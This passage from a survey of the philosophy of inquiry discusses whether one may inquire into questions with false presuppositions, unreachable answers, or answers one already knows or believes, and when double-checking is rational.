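| Neglectful | "Will Willow read *Frankenstein* or *Ulysses*?", when she may read *Beloved* | The asker has not ruled out a third possibility |
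| Moore-paradoxical | "How come the train has left and I don't know it has?" | The presupposition may be true, but the asker cannot know it |
| "Duh" | Matt's question about his wallet | The answer follows from what he knows |
| Self-answering | "What colour is your grey jacket?" | Whatever shows that there is an answer also supplies it |
| Epistemically incoherent | "Who stole the tarts? And how come I know who stole them?" | The follow-up presupposes that the asker can answer the original question |

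The explanation of the train question works for people who know outright that the question has an answer. Extending it to everyone requires stronger assumptions about what people can know by deduction, and Willard-Kyle and colleagues do not fully accept those assumptions.

They attach special importance to the last two kinds, because neither condition of evocation rules them out on its own. The colour question would be answerable if someone knew that the jacket was grey and open if they did not, so it cannot meet both conditions at once. Willard-Kyle and colleagues conclude that the two conditions belong to one norm. But someone who accepted the knowledge norm and the ban on asking what one knows as separate norms would also have to avoid the grey-jacket question, so the example supports having both requirements more than it supports merging them.

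Willard-Kyle (2024), in *Ignorance, soundness, and norms of inquiry*, argues that people can be ignorant only of truths. Nobody knows that the earth is flat, but nobody is ignorant of it either, because it is false. Similarly, people do not know whether England or France is closer to Middle-earth, but they are not ignorant of it, because the question has no true answer. If inquiry requires ignorance in this sense, and not just a lack of knowledge, it requires a question with a true answer. This does not show that the inquirer must know that the question has one, so it does not establish the knowledge norm.

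### Inquiry that starts from a mistake

The knowledge norm and the evoked-question norm seem hard on people who are wrong about something. In *Inquiry for the Mistaken and Confused*, Falbo imagines Gertrude, who is wondering why Bertrand Russell quit smoking. She thinks it might have been for his health, or because his wife hated the smell. In fact Russell never quit. He told the BBC in 1959 that he stopped only to eat and sleep. Both norms forbid Gertrude's inquiry, but it may be how she finds out that she was wrong.

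Falbo proposes a more lenient norm, Epistemic Improvement, under which one may inquire into a question only if it is not rational to be sure that inquiring will fail to improve one's epistemic position on it. One can improve that position by learning the answer, understanding the subject better, becoming more confident, clearing up a confusion or giving up a false belief. If Gertrude has strong but misleading evidence that Russell quit, she may inquire. If she has overwhelming evidence that he did not, she probably may not.

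Another of Falbo's characters, Leslie, asks Victoria why she is brewing kombucha in her room. A reliable friend has just told Leslie that Victoria is doing so, the room smells of vinegar as it did last time, and Leslie is allergic to kombucha. Victoria explains that she spilled some wine and was cleaning up the stain. Leslie's question has no answer, because Victoria isn't brewing kombucha, but asking it rids Leslie of a false belief.

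Defenders of the stricter norms can say that Leslie broke a norm but has an excuse, because she reasonably thought she knew about the kombucha. Falbo thinks this gives Leslie too little credit, because given her evidence and her allergy, she ought to have asked. Falbo compares her to someone who promises to collect a friend from the airport, forgets, and then apologises. Breaking the promise was wrong, but the person should still apologise. Likewise, Leslie was right to inquire even though her belief was mistaken.

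People who realise that they lack the relevant knowledge do not have this excuse either. Suppose Tyra notices finger-sized bruises on the arms of her best friend, Lucinda, whose boyfriend has become aggressive when drunk. Tyra strongly suspects abuse but realises that she does not know it is happening. She asks how long he has been doing this, because asking bluntly whether he is abusive would make Lucinda close up. In reply to the objection that Tyra's wording is only a matter of tact, Falbo says that Tyra can be tactful and still want to know how long it has been going on.

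Falbo extends the point to beginners and experts. Young children constantly ask questions with false presuppositions, and it is hard to see how else they would learn. If God does not exist, the stricter norms imply that a philosopher who has spent decades asking why God permits evil should never have taken up the question. They also imply that Johann Joachim Becher, who proposed the phlogiston theory in 1667, should not have asked why burning things release phlogiston.

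Willard-Kyle agrees that questions with false presuppositions can be what Kareem Khalifa and Jared Millson call "engines of good inquiry", because correcting them shows where earlier thinking went wrong. But people learn from many kinds of mistake without trying to make them. When they discover that a question has a false presupposition, they stop asking it and look for a better one. This fairly describes what Gertrude would do on learning about Russell, but it does not show that she was wrong to wonder before then, which is the point in dispute.

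Another reply is that people can nearly always find a safer question. A tourist who wants coffee can ask whether there is a coffee shop in town before asking where it is, or can say "Assuming there is one, where is the coffee shop?" Willard-Kyle's norm does not apply to conditional questions like this. Falbo responds that "why" questions are harder to replace, and that a child won't think to add "assuming that the tooth fairy exists". Falbo adds that the tourist learns the same thing whichever question they ask. Someone could comply with the stricter norms by declaring that all their questions carried a silent "if the presuppositions are true", but this would not make them better at inquiring.

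This last response is convincing for people who have no reason to doubt their presuppositions, but less so for Tyra, who does have doubts. She is plausibly wondering whether the boyfriend is hurting Lucinda and, if so, for how long, even though she says something simpler. In that case, she does not break the knowledge norm in thought.

Falbo's account does not explain why the question about Earth and Mars is odd. Falbo says the false or confused belief behind questions like Gertrude's seems to be what is wrong with them. But someone asking about the planets may have no false belief and could easily learn something by looking up the answer, so Epistemic Improvement does not rule the question out. This does not refute the norm, which Falbo presents as only one necessary condition among others.

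A norm requiring reasonable belief that there is an answer would give the intuitive verdict in both cases. Leslie has good reason to think that Victoria is brewing kombucha, while the other person has no reason to ignore Venus. Willard-Kyle and colleagues allow for such a norm, since they are firmly committed only to a general version of their own, in which "background information" might mean what a person reasonably believes instead of what they know. On that reading, most of Falbo's examples do not count against the evoked-question norm, but the norm no longer guarantees that every permissible question has a true answer.

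### Answers that are out of reach

A question can have a true answer that the inquirer has no way of getting. Falbo describes Duff, a baker who tries for hours to find out the exact weight of the first loaf of bread ever baked, though he knows that no record survives. Marla, who is waiting for a doctor's appointment, studies her own brain scans for hours, though she has no idea how to read them. Both know that their questions have answers, so the knowledge norm permits their inquiries. Epistemic Improvement, however, rules them out once it is rational for Duff and Marla to be sure that they are making no progress.

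Haziza suggests that one ought to inquire into a question only if one can recognise a correct answer to it. This requirement would count against Marla sooner, and it is closer to Plato's original puzzle. Suppose Ben is trying to work out the prime factors of 105 on his own, but cannot multiply. He may know that there is an answer, and may even consider the right numbers, 3, 5 and 7, but he cannot tell that they are right. The evoked-question norm also counts against Ben if background information is what he knows and ordinary logical entailment is the test, because mathematical truths then follow from anything. But the norm would then count equally against someone who can multiply and has not yet done the calculation, so it does not identify what is wrong in Ben's case.

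Haziza leaves open what it takes to be able to recognise an answer. If trusting a reliable source is enough, Ben could satisfy the norm by asking a teacher, and Marla could do so by waiting for her doctor. They could then keep their questions, but should give up trying to find out alone. In *Questioning and Addressee Knowledge*, Haziza argues for a further norm, that inquirers should put a question only to people who know the answer. This would explain why it is odd to ask someone "Where is Ann?" without any reason to think they know, when "Do you know where Ann is?" would be fine.

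Rosa, in *Rules for the Inquiring Mind*, rejects the knowledge norm but is stricter than Falbo. Rosa holds that aiming to know the answer is what makes an activity inquiry, and concludes that people should not inquire into questions whose true answers they cannot possibly know. This rules out Duff's question, since nobody can now find out what the loaf weighed. It also rules out Gertrude's, which has no true answer to know. Rosa grants that breaking such norms sometimes benefits an inquirer but denies that this refutes the norms. Gertrude could therefore gain from her inquiry even though it was bound to miss its goal. Falbo counts such gains among the goals of inquiry, so their disagreement is largely about whether inquiry has a single goal.

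### Pseudo-questions

Some strings of words look like questions but may not express a question. Willard-Kyle's list of defective questions includes "Why did the slithy toves gyre and gimble in the wabe?", which uses words from Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky". The philosopher Amie Thomasson has argued that many debates in metaphysics are pseudo-disputes over unanswerable questions. It seems obvious that people should not inquire into pseudo-questions.

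Rosa (2025), in *Is there a norm against inquiry into pseudo-questions?*, shows that such a norm is difficult to state. Inquiry is always inquiry into some question, so if pseudo-questions are not questions, nobody can inquire into one and everybody obeys the norm automatically. A norm that can guide people needs a different account of what pseudo-questions are. Rosa examines several accounts and finds that only some of them yield genuine norms of inquiry.

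In the book, Rosa instead considers a norm against *occupying oneself* with pseudo-questions, which people can break even if there is nothing to inquire into. Rosa adds that someone who does this may be inquiring into real questions at the same time. For instance, a reader puzzling over the toves might also be trying to find out whether "gyre" means anything, which is a question with an answer the reader can look up.

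## Whether one may ask what one already knows or believes

According to the first half of Meno's dilemma, people have no need to inquire into what they already know. The ignorance norm makes the stronger claim that one ought not to inquire into a question while knowing its complete answer. The no-belief norm is stricter still, because it also rules out inquiring while one believes a complete answer, even if one doesn't know it. The ignorance norm follows from the evoked-question norm, but most defenders of the ignorance norm argue for it directly.

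### Knowing and wondering at once

"I know it's raining, but I wonder whether it's raining" sounds incoherent, perhaps because it describes something impossible. The philosopher Jason Stanley has written that anyone who wonders who went to the party certainly doesn't know who went. But if nobody can know and wonder at once, a norm against doing both is pointless, so Friedman has to show that it can happen. In her example, her colleague Alice told her a month ago that she would be spending the term in Paris. When Alice misses a talk, Friedman doesn't remember the conversation and wonders why Alice isn't there. The next day she remembers it. Remembering teaches her nothing new, so she must have known the answer even while she was wondering.

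Changing the tense supports this. "Yesterday I wondered whether Bob went to the party, but I knew he went" is not quite as bad as the present-tense version. It seems to describe someone who was confused, whereas a contradiction would remain one in the past tense.

According to Friedman, the person is suspending judgment on a question that is already closed because they know the answer. She claims only that something is epistemically amiss, not that such wondering is wrong all things considered, since working out an answer again is sometimes easier than recalling it.

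She also considers a detective who has obtained decisive proof of election-rigging illegally, cannot use it in court, and so has to keep investigating. The detective seems to be sensibly inquiring into a question whose answer he or she already knows. Friedman replies that the detective is no longer trying to find out who rigged the election, but is now pursuing a related question, such as where to find a reliable witness.

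Friedman argues that a norm against inquiring when one is *aware* that one knows the answer would make no sense without the stronger norm against inquiring whenever one knows it. If there were nothing wrong with inquiring while knowing, someone who noticed they were doing it would have no reason to stop.

Pautz (2015), in *Comments on Jane Friedman, "Inquiry and Belief"*, uses an example to give a reason to doubt this. A hiker who has water in their backpack but doesn't know it can sensibly look for water. The search becomes pointless only once they know they have it. Pautz therefore suggests amending the ignorance norm so that it applies only to people who know that they know.

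The two sides seem to picture wondering differently. If wondering is like searching for water, Pautz's weaker norm is enough. If it includes a neutral opinion that clashes with belief, the clash exists whether or not the person notices it, as with contradictory beliefs. Friedman's argument for the stronger norm therefore depends on her disputed thesis about suspending judgment.

### What a question reveals about the asker

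Listeners normally assume that people who ask a question don't know the answer. In *One Kind of Asking*, Whitcomb (2017) bases a version of the ignorance norm, "ask only if you don't know the answer", on this assumption. The norm applies only to the kind of asking aloud that makes someone inquisitive if they do it often. Exam questions don't count, because teachers can ask plenty of them without being inquisitive. Whitcomb holds that the norm partly defines this kind of asking, as the rules of a game partly define its moves. A person can break the norm and still be asking, just as a player can break a rule and still be playing.

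Since listeners assume that speakers are following the rule, asking a question suggests that the speaker doesn't know the answer. This explains what is wrong with "Am I the only omniscient being?" The question presupposes that the speaker knows everything, but asking it suggests that there is something the speaker doesn't know. The assumption also explains why people who hear "Is red a colour?" look for a joke or a hidden point, and how questions can mislead. An academic who has studied psychometrics for years can avoid being put on a committee that needs such expertise by asking the dean what psychometrics is.

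Merely believing an answer doesn't have the same effect. Suppose the speaker knows that the listener knows whether it froze last night. It is then reasonable to say "I believe that it reached freezing last night, but did it?", but replacing "believe" with "know" makes this incoherent. People who cannot answer a question can coherently add that they believe a particular answer, but not that they know it. They can also help by sending the asker to someone who knows, but saying "Ask John, there's something he believes to be the answer" would not help. Whitcomb grants that none of these arguments is very powerful alone, but thinks that together they favour a norm about knowledge over one about belief.

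One objection to a rule against asking what one already knows concerns a schoolboy who knows the answer to an exam question but is convinced that he doesn't. He asks the teacher, and seems to do nothing wrong. Whitcomb replies that we judge him leniently because he believes he doesn't know, and that he still misrepresents himself to the teacher. But someone who wonders silently misrepresents nothing to anyone, so Whitcomb's evidence supports a rule of conversation, and a ban on wondering needs separate support.

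### Answers that one has forgotten

Friedman used forgotten knowledge to prove that people can know and wonder at once. In *Wondering about What You Know*, Archer uses the case of the keys forgotten in the tennis bag against her. Their owner, whom Archer calls Beth, may be unable to recall where they are except by wondering. In another version, her observant friend Alice was with her the whole time, and Beth saves herself some trouble by asking Alice. Beth seems sensible in both versions.

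Haziza sets out Archer's argument as a dilemma:

- If a person's knowledge is accessible to them, they cannot inquire into the question it answers, so the norm forbids the impossible.
- If their knowledge is inaccessible, they can inquire, but it may be quite reasonable to do so, so the norm is false.

A defender could say that Beth's situation is less than ideal. Archer answers that forgetting is a lapse of memory, not of reason. Even if it were a lapse of reason, it would not follow that Beth does anything wrong in correcting it, since norms should help keep people out of bad situations but shouldn't forbid them from getting out.

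Sapir and van Elswyk, in *Hedging and the ignorance norm on inquiry*, reply by distinguishing *primary* impropriety, which is breaching a norm, from *secondary* impropriety, which is doing what one has good reason to believe breaches it. A driver whose speedometer reads too low may break the speed limit with every reason to think they are within it, which is only a primary impropriety. If the speedometer reads too high, the driver may commit only a secondary impropriety, by staying within the limit with every reason to think they are over it.

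Beth is like the first driver. She knows where her keys are, so her inquiry breaks the ignorance norm, but she reasonably believes that she doesn't know. Sapir and van Elswyk call this "well-intentioned inquiry" and regard it as typically excusable. They contrast Beth with Nikolai, who has no excuse. He knows that he has some leftover milk, yet he wonders whether he has any and opens the fridge to check.

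This reply works only if the inquirer believes they don't know the answer. Haziza, crediting an unpublished paper by Julia Smith, points out that people with an answer on the tip of their tongue often believe they do know it. Beth might be sure she knows where the keys are, but be unable to recall it and go on wondering. She would then be breaking the norm knowingly, like Nikolai, and would no longer have that excuse.

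*Suboptimal Knowledge; or, Groundwork for a Theory of Epistemic Hygiene* discusses an example of this kind from Falbo. Sahar is filling in an audition form for a talent show and can't recall the title of the song she has been drumming to for months, though she knows that she knows it. She remembers that it is by the band Rush and came out in 1975, so she searches online for their album from that year. When she sees the owl on the cover, she remembers the title, "Fly By Night".

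Friedman had set tip-of-the-tongue cases aside. She suggests that someone who runs through the alphabet to recall a name isn't really wondering what the name is, because they think they already have the answer. That is plausible in the alphabet case, but less so for Sahar, who does exactly what someone who had never known the title would do. One could reply that Sahar doesn't know the title until she sees the cover, but Friedman could hardly say this, since she claims to have known where Alice was on a day when she couldn't recall it.

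A simpler option is to restrict the norm to knowledge that a person can call to mind. Beth and Sahar would then comply with it, while Nikolai would still violate it. The restricted norm faces the first half of Archer's dilemma, but that half assumes that nobody can wonder about a question while aware of its answer. Haziza notes that this assumption is justified only if forgotten knowledge is our only reason for thinking that people can inquire into a question whose answer they know. Nikolai is hard to imagine, but it is easier to imagine someone who goes back to the stove for the tenth time, fully aware that it is off.

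### Whether belief closes a question too

Friedman argues for the no-belief norm using three versions of the detective Morse. Each is called out after somebody shoots an Oxford doctor through her window. The first has no idea who did it and is curious. The second did it himself and is only pretending to investigate. The third is innocent but convinced that he is the killer, because an old enemy has planted false memories in his mind and false evidence in his flat.

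The third Morse has a false belief and no knowledge, yet it is as hard to imagine him wondering who shot the doctor as it is with the second Morse. Friedman concludes that belief is enough to close a question. She also describes a fourth, crooked Morse, who wants the killer convicted but has already learned the name from his gangster friends. He too is only pretending to wonder, so the fear of being caught does not explain the difference between pretending to wonder and really wondering.

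Sapir and van Elswyk reply that the third Morse not only believes that he is the killer but has good reason to think he *knows* it. If he wondered who the killer was, he would be doing something he had good reason to think the ignorance norm forbids. That would be a secondary impropriety, and no further norm is needed to explain it. They treat "Morse killed the doctor, but I wonder who killed the doctor" similarly. Friedman takes the first half to express a belief. On a popular though disputed view, however, people who assert something present themselves as knowing it, so the ignorance norm can explain why the sentence sounds so bad.

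To separate the two norms, we need someone who believes an answer and is aware of not knowing it. People who hedge their statements can be in this position. Boris looks in the fridge without his glasses and comes to believe that there is milk, though the carton might contain kefir, which comes in similar packaging. He tells his wife that he believes there is milk but doesn't really know, and that he will find his glasses and check again. Anna, asked by a friend who went to a party, says she believes that only Borya was there, but that she doesn't know this and can't help wondering who went. The word "only" makes her answer a complete one. Neither says anything odd, though both seem to be breaking the no-belief norm.

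Friedman had anticipated remarks such as "I believe Alice left for the day, but let me check". She suggests that "believe" may only soften the statement, and notes that the second half reports an action, not an interrogative attitude. But Anna does report an interrogative attitude, since she says she is wondering. And Sapir and van Elswyk argue that the softening use of "I believe" still implies belief, because it is contradictory to say "There is milk, I believe" and then deny believing it.

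Barer sentences are harder to judge. Archer hears nothing wrong with "I am wondering whether the bank is open, but I believe it is", but Sapir and van Elswyk find such sentences awkward. They suggest that this is because the listener can't tell whether the speaker is hedging or claiming to know.

Questions like "Isn't gold an element?" are similar, because the asker plainly leans towards an answer. Jared Millson has defended the no-belief norm by saying that these askers are highly confident of the answer but don't outright believe it. That defence doesn't cover Boris and Anna, who say outright what they believe.

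Pautz's examples don't depend on wording. Johnny believes in God because of what adults have told him. He goes to church and relies on the belief in his everyday reasoning. He also reads philosophers on whether God exists, because he wants to know, or at least to be surer. Similarly, someone whose good friend has been accused of theft may believe the friend is innocent and still investigate. Neither inquirer seems irrational, and Pautz explains this by saying that it isn't irrational to have one thing while seeking something better.

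The no-belief norm would permit both inquiries if the inquirer first gave up the belief. That requirement is reasonable for the traveller with the out-of-date timetable but strange for Johnny, who would apparently have to stop believing in God each time he opened one of his books.

Friedman offers another argument for the norm, from cases where a mistake would be serious. Someone who desperately needs to catch a train should check the time again, and many people also find it intuitive that this person shouldn't yet believe that the train leaves at seven. According to the no-belief norm, the traveller ought not to inquire while believing, so if they ought to inquire, they ought not to believe. This inference assumes that if someone ought to do one of two incompatible things, they ought not to do the other.

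Sapir and van Elswyk doubt that high stakes require giving up the belief. In their example, a friend rings Hannah to ask whether her bank opens on Sunday. Hannah replies that she believes so, but that she was just about to check the website because so much depends on it. Her reply seems sensible, and she needn't become undecided before she looks.

By "belief" Friedman means a settled opinion, and the opinions of Boris, Johnny and Hannah don't seem settled, so perhaps they don't fully believe what they say they believe. But Friedman also hopes to be describing the state that ordinary speakers call believing or thinking, which she allows is compatible with doubt, and by that standard all three are believers. The no-belief norm is much more plausible for people who regard the matter as closed, but those people usually take themselves to know, so the ignorance norm already counts against their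 inquiring. Sapir and van Elswyk conclude that nothing short of knowledge makes it improper to inquire, as long as the inquirer has no good reason to think they know.

### Explaining the odd sentences without a norm

Even the ignorance norm may not be needed to explain why "I know it's raining, but I wonder whether it's raining" sounds bad. Woodard's *The Ignorance Norm & Paradoxical Assertions* explains it by what the speaker is doing in the conversation. Someone who asserts that the stove is off is proposing that everyone present take this for granted. Someone who wonders aloud whether it is off is treating the matter as unsettled. When two different people make these remarks, the second is declining the first one's proposal, which is not odd. A single speaker who makes both remarks undercuts their own assertion. So the fault may lie entirely in saying both things, and there may be nothing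 wrong with wondering about something one knows.

An advantage of this explanation is that Woodard doesn't have to excuse Beth or Sahar. It also predicts that the order of the remarks matters. "She's wondering whether the stove is off, though she knows that it is" should sound better than the same report with its halves reversed, and some people hear nothing wrong with the first version.

It doesn't explain another of Friedman's examples as easily. Some colleagues are planning a surprise party for John. One of them talks to him and reports that John thinks everyone is going home after work, but is wondering where everyone is going after work. The speaker isn't proposing that the colleagues take it for granted that everyone is going home, since they all know about the party. Yet the report is baffling, seemingly because of John's state of mind. The ignorance norm could explain this if "thinks"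 suggests here that John takes himself to know.

Woodard also questions how much we can infer about rationality from such sentences. "I know it, but I don't know it for sure" sounds odd too, but few philosophers conclude from this that knowledge requires certainty. Other sentences support the opposite view, since people can say that they know they bought all the ingredients but are double-checking "just to be sure".

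If forced to choose, Woodard would keep the ignorance norm for wondering and give up the assumption that every inquiry involves wondering or some other interrogative attitude. A norm could then forbid wondering about what one knows without forbidding inquiry into it. Woodard's explanation of the odd sentences is also compatible with a norm against wondering about what one is certain of. Haziza describes a related proposal by Jeremy Goodman and Ben Holguín, that one ought not to inquire into a question while *sure* of its answer. Their norm would let Boris and Anna keep asking, along with anyone who knows an answer without being sure of it.

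## Double-checking, and what inquiry must achieve before it ends

Deming locks her front door when she leaves for work. She knows that she has locked it, but she walks back and tries the handle to be sure. In *Why Double-Check?*, Woodard argues that this can be perfectly rational, and that Deming can still know the door is locked while she checks it.

Woodard defines double-checking as inquiring into something after forming a belief about it, without having forgotten that one did. People who have lost track of their keys are therefore not double-checking. The definition also excludes checks that are only for show, as when Eliza, who is certain that she bought cinema tickets, looks up the confirmation email to forward it to an anxious friend. She isn't inquiring, whereas Gwenyth, who thinks that she bought tickets but looks for the email to make sure, is.

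Hardly anyone denies that a person can know something at eight o'clock and sensibly check it at five past, but philosophers disagree about what happens during the check. Some hold that the person stops knowing it. Others hold that the person may still know it, but that checking is irrational if so. Woodard rejects both views.

### What a check can add to knowledge

Woodard describes four people who each know something and check it:

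| Person | What they know | How they check | What the check can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deming | The door is locked | Tries the handle | Certainty, or knowledge that she knows |
| Riley | The answer to an exam question is x = 15 | Puts 15 back into the equation | Greater confidence |
| Sam | He packed a small bottle of sriracha on Monday | Looks in his bag on Thursday | Resilience: new evidence is less likely to make him give up the belief |
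| Carla | Blood platelets contain "dense bodies", which her field found with light microscopes | Looks for them with an electron microscope | Greater justification, and protection against errors peculiar to one method |

All four can gain these things even if they already knew the answer. If knowledge required complete certainty, or protection against every source of error, people would know very little. Everyday speech also separates knowledge from certainty. The second clause adds information in "I know it; in fact, I'm certain of it," but not in "I know it; in fact, it's true."

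Friedman said that the detective with inadmissible proof had moved on to a related question. A critic could similarly say that Deming is asking whether she *knows* that the door is locked. Woodard replies that this confuses a person's reason for checking with the question they are checking. Deming may try the handle to know that she knows, but she does so by finding out whether the door is locked. In Riley's case, it is hard to name any question Riley could be asking except whether x is 15.

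Falbo shares Woodard's view that people can inquire without wondering. Someone double-checking a door may want to confirm *that* it is locked, which is a desire about a proposition. Deming could therefore try the handle even if people were forbidden to wonder about what they know.

Weatherson (2024), in *Inquiry*, argues that checking what one knows can be worthwhile because inquirers sometimes have good reasons not to use everything they have. He is answering the argument that such checking is pointless because people can reason from their beliefs, so Deming could reason "The door is locked, therefore the door is locked" and close the inquiry at once. Suppose Florian has weighed his coffee beans on his best scales and starts to wonder whether the scales still work. It wouldn't help to compare their reading of 24 grams with his knowledge that the beans weigh 24 grams, since that knowledge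 came from the same scales. He would do better to use his backup scales, even if they are less reliable, because they might reveal a fault in the first pair.

Weatherson takes from Guido Melchior the idea that checking aims at sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would not hold it if it were false. Someone can learn what one newspaper reported about last night's game by reading the result in another, given that both papers are reliable. This gives them knowledge, but it doesn't check what the first paper printed, because the second would report the same result even if the first had a misprint. Reasoning from a belief to itself cannot make the belief more sensitive either, so a person who wants sensitivity has to stop using the belief as a premise, though they can continue to hold it.

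Weatherson gives other reasons for inquiring into what one already knows, though he doesn't regard any of the examples as conclusive. An inspector may have to do a random check on premises he inspected a few days ago. A person who has learned from a trusted friend that eating meat is wrong may want to understand why, and may go about it just as if they were still deciding whether it is wrong. These two examples are less persuasive than Florian's, because the inspector is doing his job and the other person seems to be asking a different question, namely why eating meat is wrong.

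### Checking again and again

If Deming may check once, it is not obvious why she should ever stop. Friedman (2019), in *Checking Again*, describes someone who turns off the stove after breakfast and looks at the dial before leaving, to be safe. They worry that they misread the dial, so they look again, and then that the dial is broken, so they feel the burner. They phone a neighbour, who says the stove is off, and then a friend, in case the neighbour is unreliable. This is plainly a waste of time, but Friedman asks whether anything is *epistemically* wrong with it, given that the person keeps getting more evidence. She sets aside compulsive disorders and habits such as patting one's pockets.

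On her account, repeated checking is a cycle. The person settles the question by believing that the stove is off. They then start to doubt this and reopen the question, which, on Friedman's view of inquiry, involves suspending judgment. They check the stove, believe again that it is off, and later start to doubt again. The person therefore alternates between belief and suspended judgment, and their evidence has to be good enough for belief at one stage and weak enough for suspension at the other.

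If a checker's evidence that the stove is off gets worse with each check, their belief that it is off eventually becomes unjustified. The "climbing checker", whose evidence gets better each time, is more puzzling. There is nothing wrong with this person's belief, so if they are making a mistake, it must be in suspending judgment.

Friedman thinks it is sometimes acceptable to suspend judgment even when one's evidence would justify belief. People double-check addresses, recipes and proofs without having lost any evidence about them, and this is often a good way to maintain one's beliefs. She concludes that the same evidence can sometimes justify either belief or suspended judgment, though not both at once, and calls this the Overlap Thesis.

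But the overlap has limits. If a guest has been chatting with Joe on the sofa at a party and goes out to fetch snacks, their evidence is too good for them to be agnostic about whether Joe is at the party. Friedman calls such evidence "suspension-proof". If evidence can sometimes require belief, as many epistemologists think, then she says it can presumably also forbid suspending judgment. The climbing checker's evidence will eventually become suspension-proof, and after that they can reopen the question only by adopting an unjustified attitude.

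Epistemic norms can therefore require people to stop inquiring even when they know that another check would improve their evidence. They may still accept new evidence that comes to them, for example if the building's superintendent happens to ring and mentions that the stove is off. Friedman doesn't set a maximum number of checks, and she allows that the limit may depend on the stakes.

Friedman and Woodard both let people double-check some of what they know. On Friedman's account, however, Deming has to stop believing that the door is locked during the check. Friedman is also less comfortable with double-checking by people who are fully aware that they know the answer, and tentatively suggests that suspension-proof evidence is closely related to that awareness. This suggestion fits badly with her own example of patients who hope that their doctors will look at the chart before an amputation,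 even if the doctors know which arm to remove. It would be strange if the patients hoped for this only when the doctors were not fully aware that they knew. Friedman could reply that evidence takes longer to become suspension-proof when so much is at stake.

Her explanation also requires that inquirers suspend judgment. Woodard accepts that people shouldn't believe something while suspending judgment about it, but denies that a checker must suspend judgment. Checkers do need to be open on the question, but Woodard thinks it is enough that they are willing to be proved wrong or want to improve their grounds. If the climbing checker hasn't suspended judgment, they have no unjustified attitude, so we need another explanation of what has gone wrong.

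Weatherson defends double-checking with a case from Jessica Brown. A surgeon who examined a patient in the morning looks at the notes before removing the diseased left kidney. A nurse tells a puzzled student that of course the surgeon knows which kidney it is, but that she shouldn't operate without checking. The first check is justified because it protects against the surgeon having misremembered the morning's appointment. That reason doesn't justify a seventeenth check, which would protect only against her having misread the notes sixteen times. Weatherson assumes by default that inquiring into what one knows is a mistake, unless there is some further epistemic gain worth having.

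This explanation has the considerable advantage of not depending on what inquirers suspend judgment about. But it relies heavily on a judgment about when checking is worth doing. The person with the stove learns a little from each new kind of test, so Weatherson has to say that the later gains are too small to bother with, which seems to depend on the stakes and the time and effort involved as well as the evidence. Friedman was looking for a fault that would remain even if checking took no time or effort.

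### Three attempts to keep the restriction

Defenders of a ban on inquiring into what one knows could say that Deming doesn't know that the door is locked once she starts to check. On some theories, a person fully believes something only if they have ruled out the possibility of error, at least for practical purposes. Other theories make knowledge depend on the person's practical situation. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, for example, hold that a person knows something only if it is rational for them to do whatever would be rational on the assumption that it is true. In one of Woodard's examples, LeBron believes that the train on platform A goes to Manhattan. He would rather check than risk boarding the wrong train, though he wouldn't bother if he assumed that it goes to Manhattan. By Fantl and McGrath's standard, he doesn't know where the train is going, so neither Friedman's norm nor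 any other ban on inquiring into what one knows applies to him.

That may be the right verdict on LeBron, but the strategy has odd results in other cases. Alysha studies hard for a maths exam, finishes early and checks her answers. Brad studied less and has no time to check his. If checking destroys knowledge, Alysha loses her knowledge of the answers while Brad keeps his. *Inquiry beyond knowledge* (Beddor 2024) illustrates a related problem, due to Charity Anderson and John Hawthorne. Tess knows that the Western Roman Empire fell in 476. Before a test, her teacher gives the class five minutes with the textbook. It is now sensible for Tess to check the date, so on a theory like Fantl and McGrath's she no longer knows it. On the same theory, she regains her knowledge when the teacher announces a $10,000 charge for opening the book, and loses it again when the teacher says the charge was a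 joke.

The strategy also doesn't apply to some people who double-check. Riley would want to check the answer even on the assumption that x is 15, and has to assume this to substitute 15 into the equation. Woodard admits that, on the assumption that the door is locked, Deming might not want to walk back, but the argument requires only that some examples succeed.

Weatherson, who also thinks that knowledge depends on what a person is inquiring into, tries to separate cases where the inquirer knows the answer from cases where she doesn't. Tori is a historian who has found anomalies in some documents and is investigating whether the Battle of Hastings took place in 1067. According to Weatherson, while she is investigating she doesn't know that it took place in 1066, because she can't take that date for granted when it might be wrong. The surgeon can still know which kidney is diseased, because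 she sets her knowledge aside for a different reason, to make her belief more sensitive. But the distinction is hard to apply, because the surgeon wants a more sensitive belief in case she has misremembered, which sounds much like thinking her belief might be wrong.

Another way to keep the restriction is to extend Millson's defence of the no-belief norm and say that checkers are very confident but have no outright belief. Woodard notes that Millson also recognised problems with this defence. It conflicts with the popular view that believing something just is being confident enough of it. And if someone asks "Jim smokes, doesn't he?", a listener can object "No, he doesn't. He quit last year", just as if the speaker had asserted that Jim smokes, so the asker seems to have expressed a belief. The proposal also raises a problem about Deming's knowledge. Most philosophers think that knowing requires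 believing, so if Deming has no belief that the door is locked, she doesn't know it either, and Alysha's loss of knowledge needs a new explanation.

Goodman and Holguín replace the ignorance norm with a weaker one, which forbids inquiring into a question while one is *sure* of its answer. Their norm gives the right result for Deming and Tess, who know but aren't sure, and it explains why adding "just to be sure" makes a check sound sensible. It is less convincing for Carla, whose team could be sure that dense bodies exist and still want to confirm it with a method that doesn't share the weaknesses of light microscopy. Beddor describes a similar case, in which the detective Hercule Poirot is certain that the butler is the murderer because the gardener said so. The gardener is telling the truth, but could easily have been lying to cover up his own guilt. A DNA test would give Poirot a better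 basis for his certainty, even though it couldn't make him any more certain.

The norm also doesn't forbid the person at the stove from checking again and again if they never feel sure. This is not a counterexample, because one norm need not forbid every mistake. But it does mean that not feeling sure isn't enough to make another check reasonable.

### Whether inquiry aims at knowledge

Many philosophers think that inquiry aims at knowledge, which would give it a natural end. Whitcomb wrote in 2010 that inquiring after one knows is "like continuing to eat after being nourished". Christoph Kelp treats knowledge as inquiry's constitutive aim, meaning that aiming at knowledge is part of what makes an activity inquiry. Palmira (2024), in *Higher-order evidence and the duty to double-check*, explains Kelp's approach with a comparison from Ernest Sosa. People judge beans, machines and baristas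 by what they contribute to a good cup of coffee. On Kelp's view, people can similarly judge the way someone starts an inquiry, gathers evidence and stops by what each step contributes to knowledge. This view implies that Poirot may close a case when he knows who did it.

Deriving the ignorance norm from this aim requires a further principle, roughly that one ought not to engage in an activity once one has achieved its aim. Haziza's example of a professor who repeats an announcement counts against this principle. The aim of announcing an exam date is presumably that the students know it. Even if they all know it after the first announcement, the professor does nothing wrong by announcing it again the following week.

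If one replies that the second announcement has a different aim, such as making sure the students don't forget, Sam can say the same about looking in his bag, since he wants a belief that will last until his trip. At most, the knowledge aim implies that once people know, it no longer gives them a reason to go on. They may have other reasons, and having no reason to go on is different from having a duty to stop. Whitcomb's comparison has the same gap, since there is usually nothing wrong with eating dessert.

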